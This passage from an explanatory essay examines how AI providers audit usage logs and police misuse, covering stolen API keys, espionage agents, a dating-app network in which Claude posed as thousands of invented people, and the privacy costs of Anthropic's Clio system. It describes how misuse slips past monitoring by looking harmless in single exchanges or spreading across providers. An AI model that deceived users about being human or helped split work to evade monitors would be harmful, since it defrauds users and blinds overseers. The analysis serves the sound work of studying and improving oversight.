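Account holders can also be victims. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to the model. The log records these requests under the key owner's account, so an auditor who counted misuse by account would have blamed the people whose keys the hacker had stolen.

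Agents make the labels still harder to interpret. In a Chinese espionage operation, 13 agents collected material from websites on a schedule, so the log could fill with requests while the operators were away. Even the program's standing instructions may look harmless.

A network of dating apps shows how badly the counts can mislead. It used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones over two weeks in April 2026. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages. The apps' customers wrote sincerely, believing they were talking to humans. An auditor who labelled the customers' messages could have reported a surge in people seeking company from AI.

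The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the fraud wasn't visible in any one exchange. The operator did instruct the invented people never to admit that they were automated. An auditor should record that as an output constraint set by the operator, but it is a weak sign of misuse because the developer of a legitimate game might also want its characters to stay in role.

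Some operations use more than one provider's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a group that asked ChatGPT for video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. The February 2026 edition notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each provider may therefore see only parts that look harmless, and would need information from the others to connect them.

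Even within one log, grouping conversations finds only what many of them have in common. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. That requires classifiers that examine each conversation, and most of their flags may be wrong when the harm is rare.

### Using the same data to police users

For these reasons, Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups. Authorised staff read the flagged conversations first. This protects innocent users from losing their accounts, but a stranger may read about their health or marriage because of a classifier error.

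People may accept a provider counting how many users ask about health but object to it using the same analysis to investigate them. Clio serves both purposes. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, the company turns off two of its privacy protections, the removal of small groups and the final check for private information. Authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts.

Clio's searches for misuse leave off the protection that hides small groups, because it would hide a ring of ten fraudsters as well as ten patients with a rare disease. These searches are therefore not covered by Anthropic's privacy tests, which were run on Clio with all its protections on. In those tests, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, and none of the final group descriptions did.

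Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. They reply that using Clio for safety is consistent with Anthropic's terms and privacy policy, and that only a small number of staff can see the results. They also argue that describing Clio publicly is better than building it in secret, and say that Anthropic consulted civil society groups and made changes in response.

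The case for some monitoring is strong, because nobody could have found the keyword accounts by reading one conversation at a time. The argument that users agreed to the terms is weaker, because a practice can comply with a privacy policy and still surprise most of them. The consultations also raised the question of government access to the data. Anthropic's 2026 report describes sharing findings about several operations with authorities. That is much narrower than giving a government access to the log, but users have reason to ask where the limit is.

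In that report, Anthropic argues that providers should go further for advanced biology. Requests alone can't reveal a researcher's intent, so it wants providers to keep enough data to identify misuse and to verify users through account and institutional information. This would let known researchers do work that a classifier might otherwise block, but it could exclude capable scientists without a recognised employer.

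Monitoring could also hide unmet needs from the audit, because people may not ask about drugs or an abusive partner if they fear that staff will read the question. None of these reports measured how often that happens.

A provider can keep measuring usage separate from investigating misuse. The labels in OpenAI's Signals aren't linked to accounts, so they can show that a type of request is growing but not who sent it. Investigators then need a separate system with its own rules about who may read what. The provider could publish how many accounts that system flagged, how many of those accounts had conversations read by staff, and how many staff then cleared. The last figure would show how many innocent people had their conversations read.
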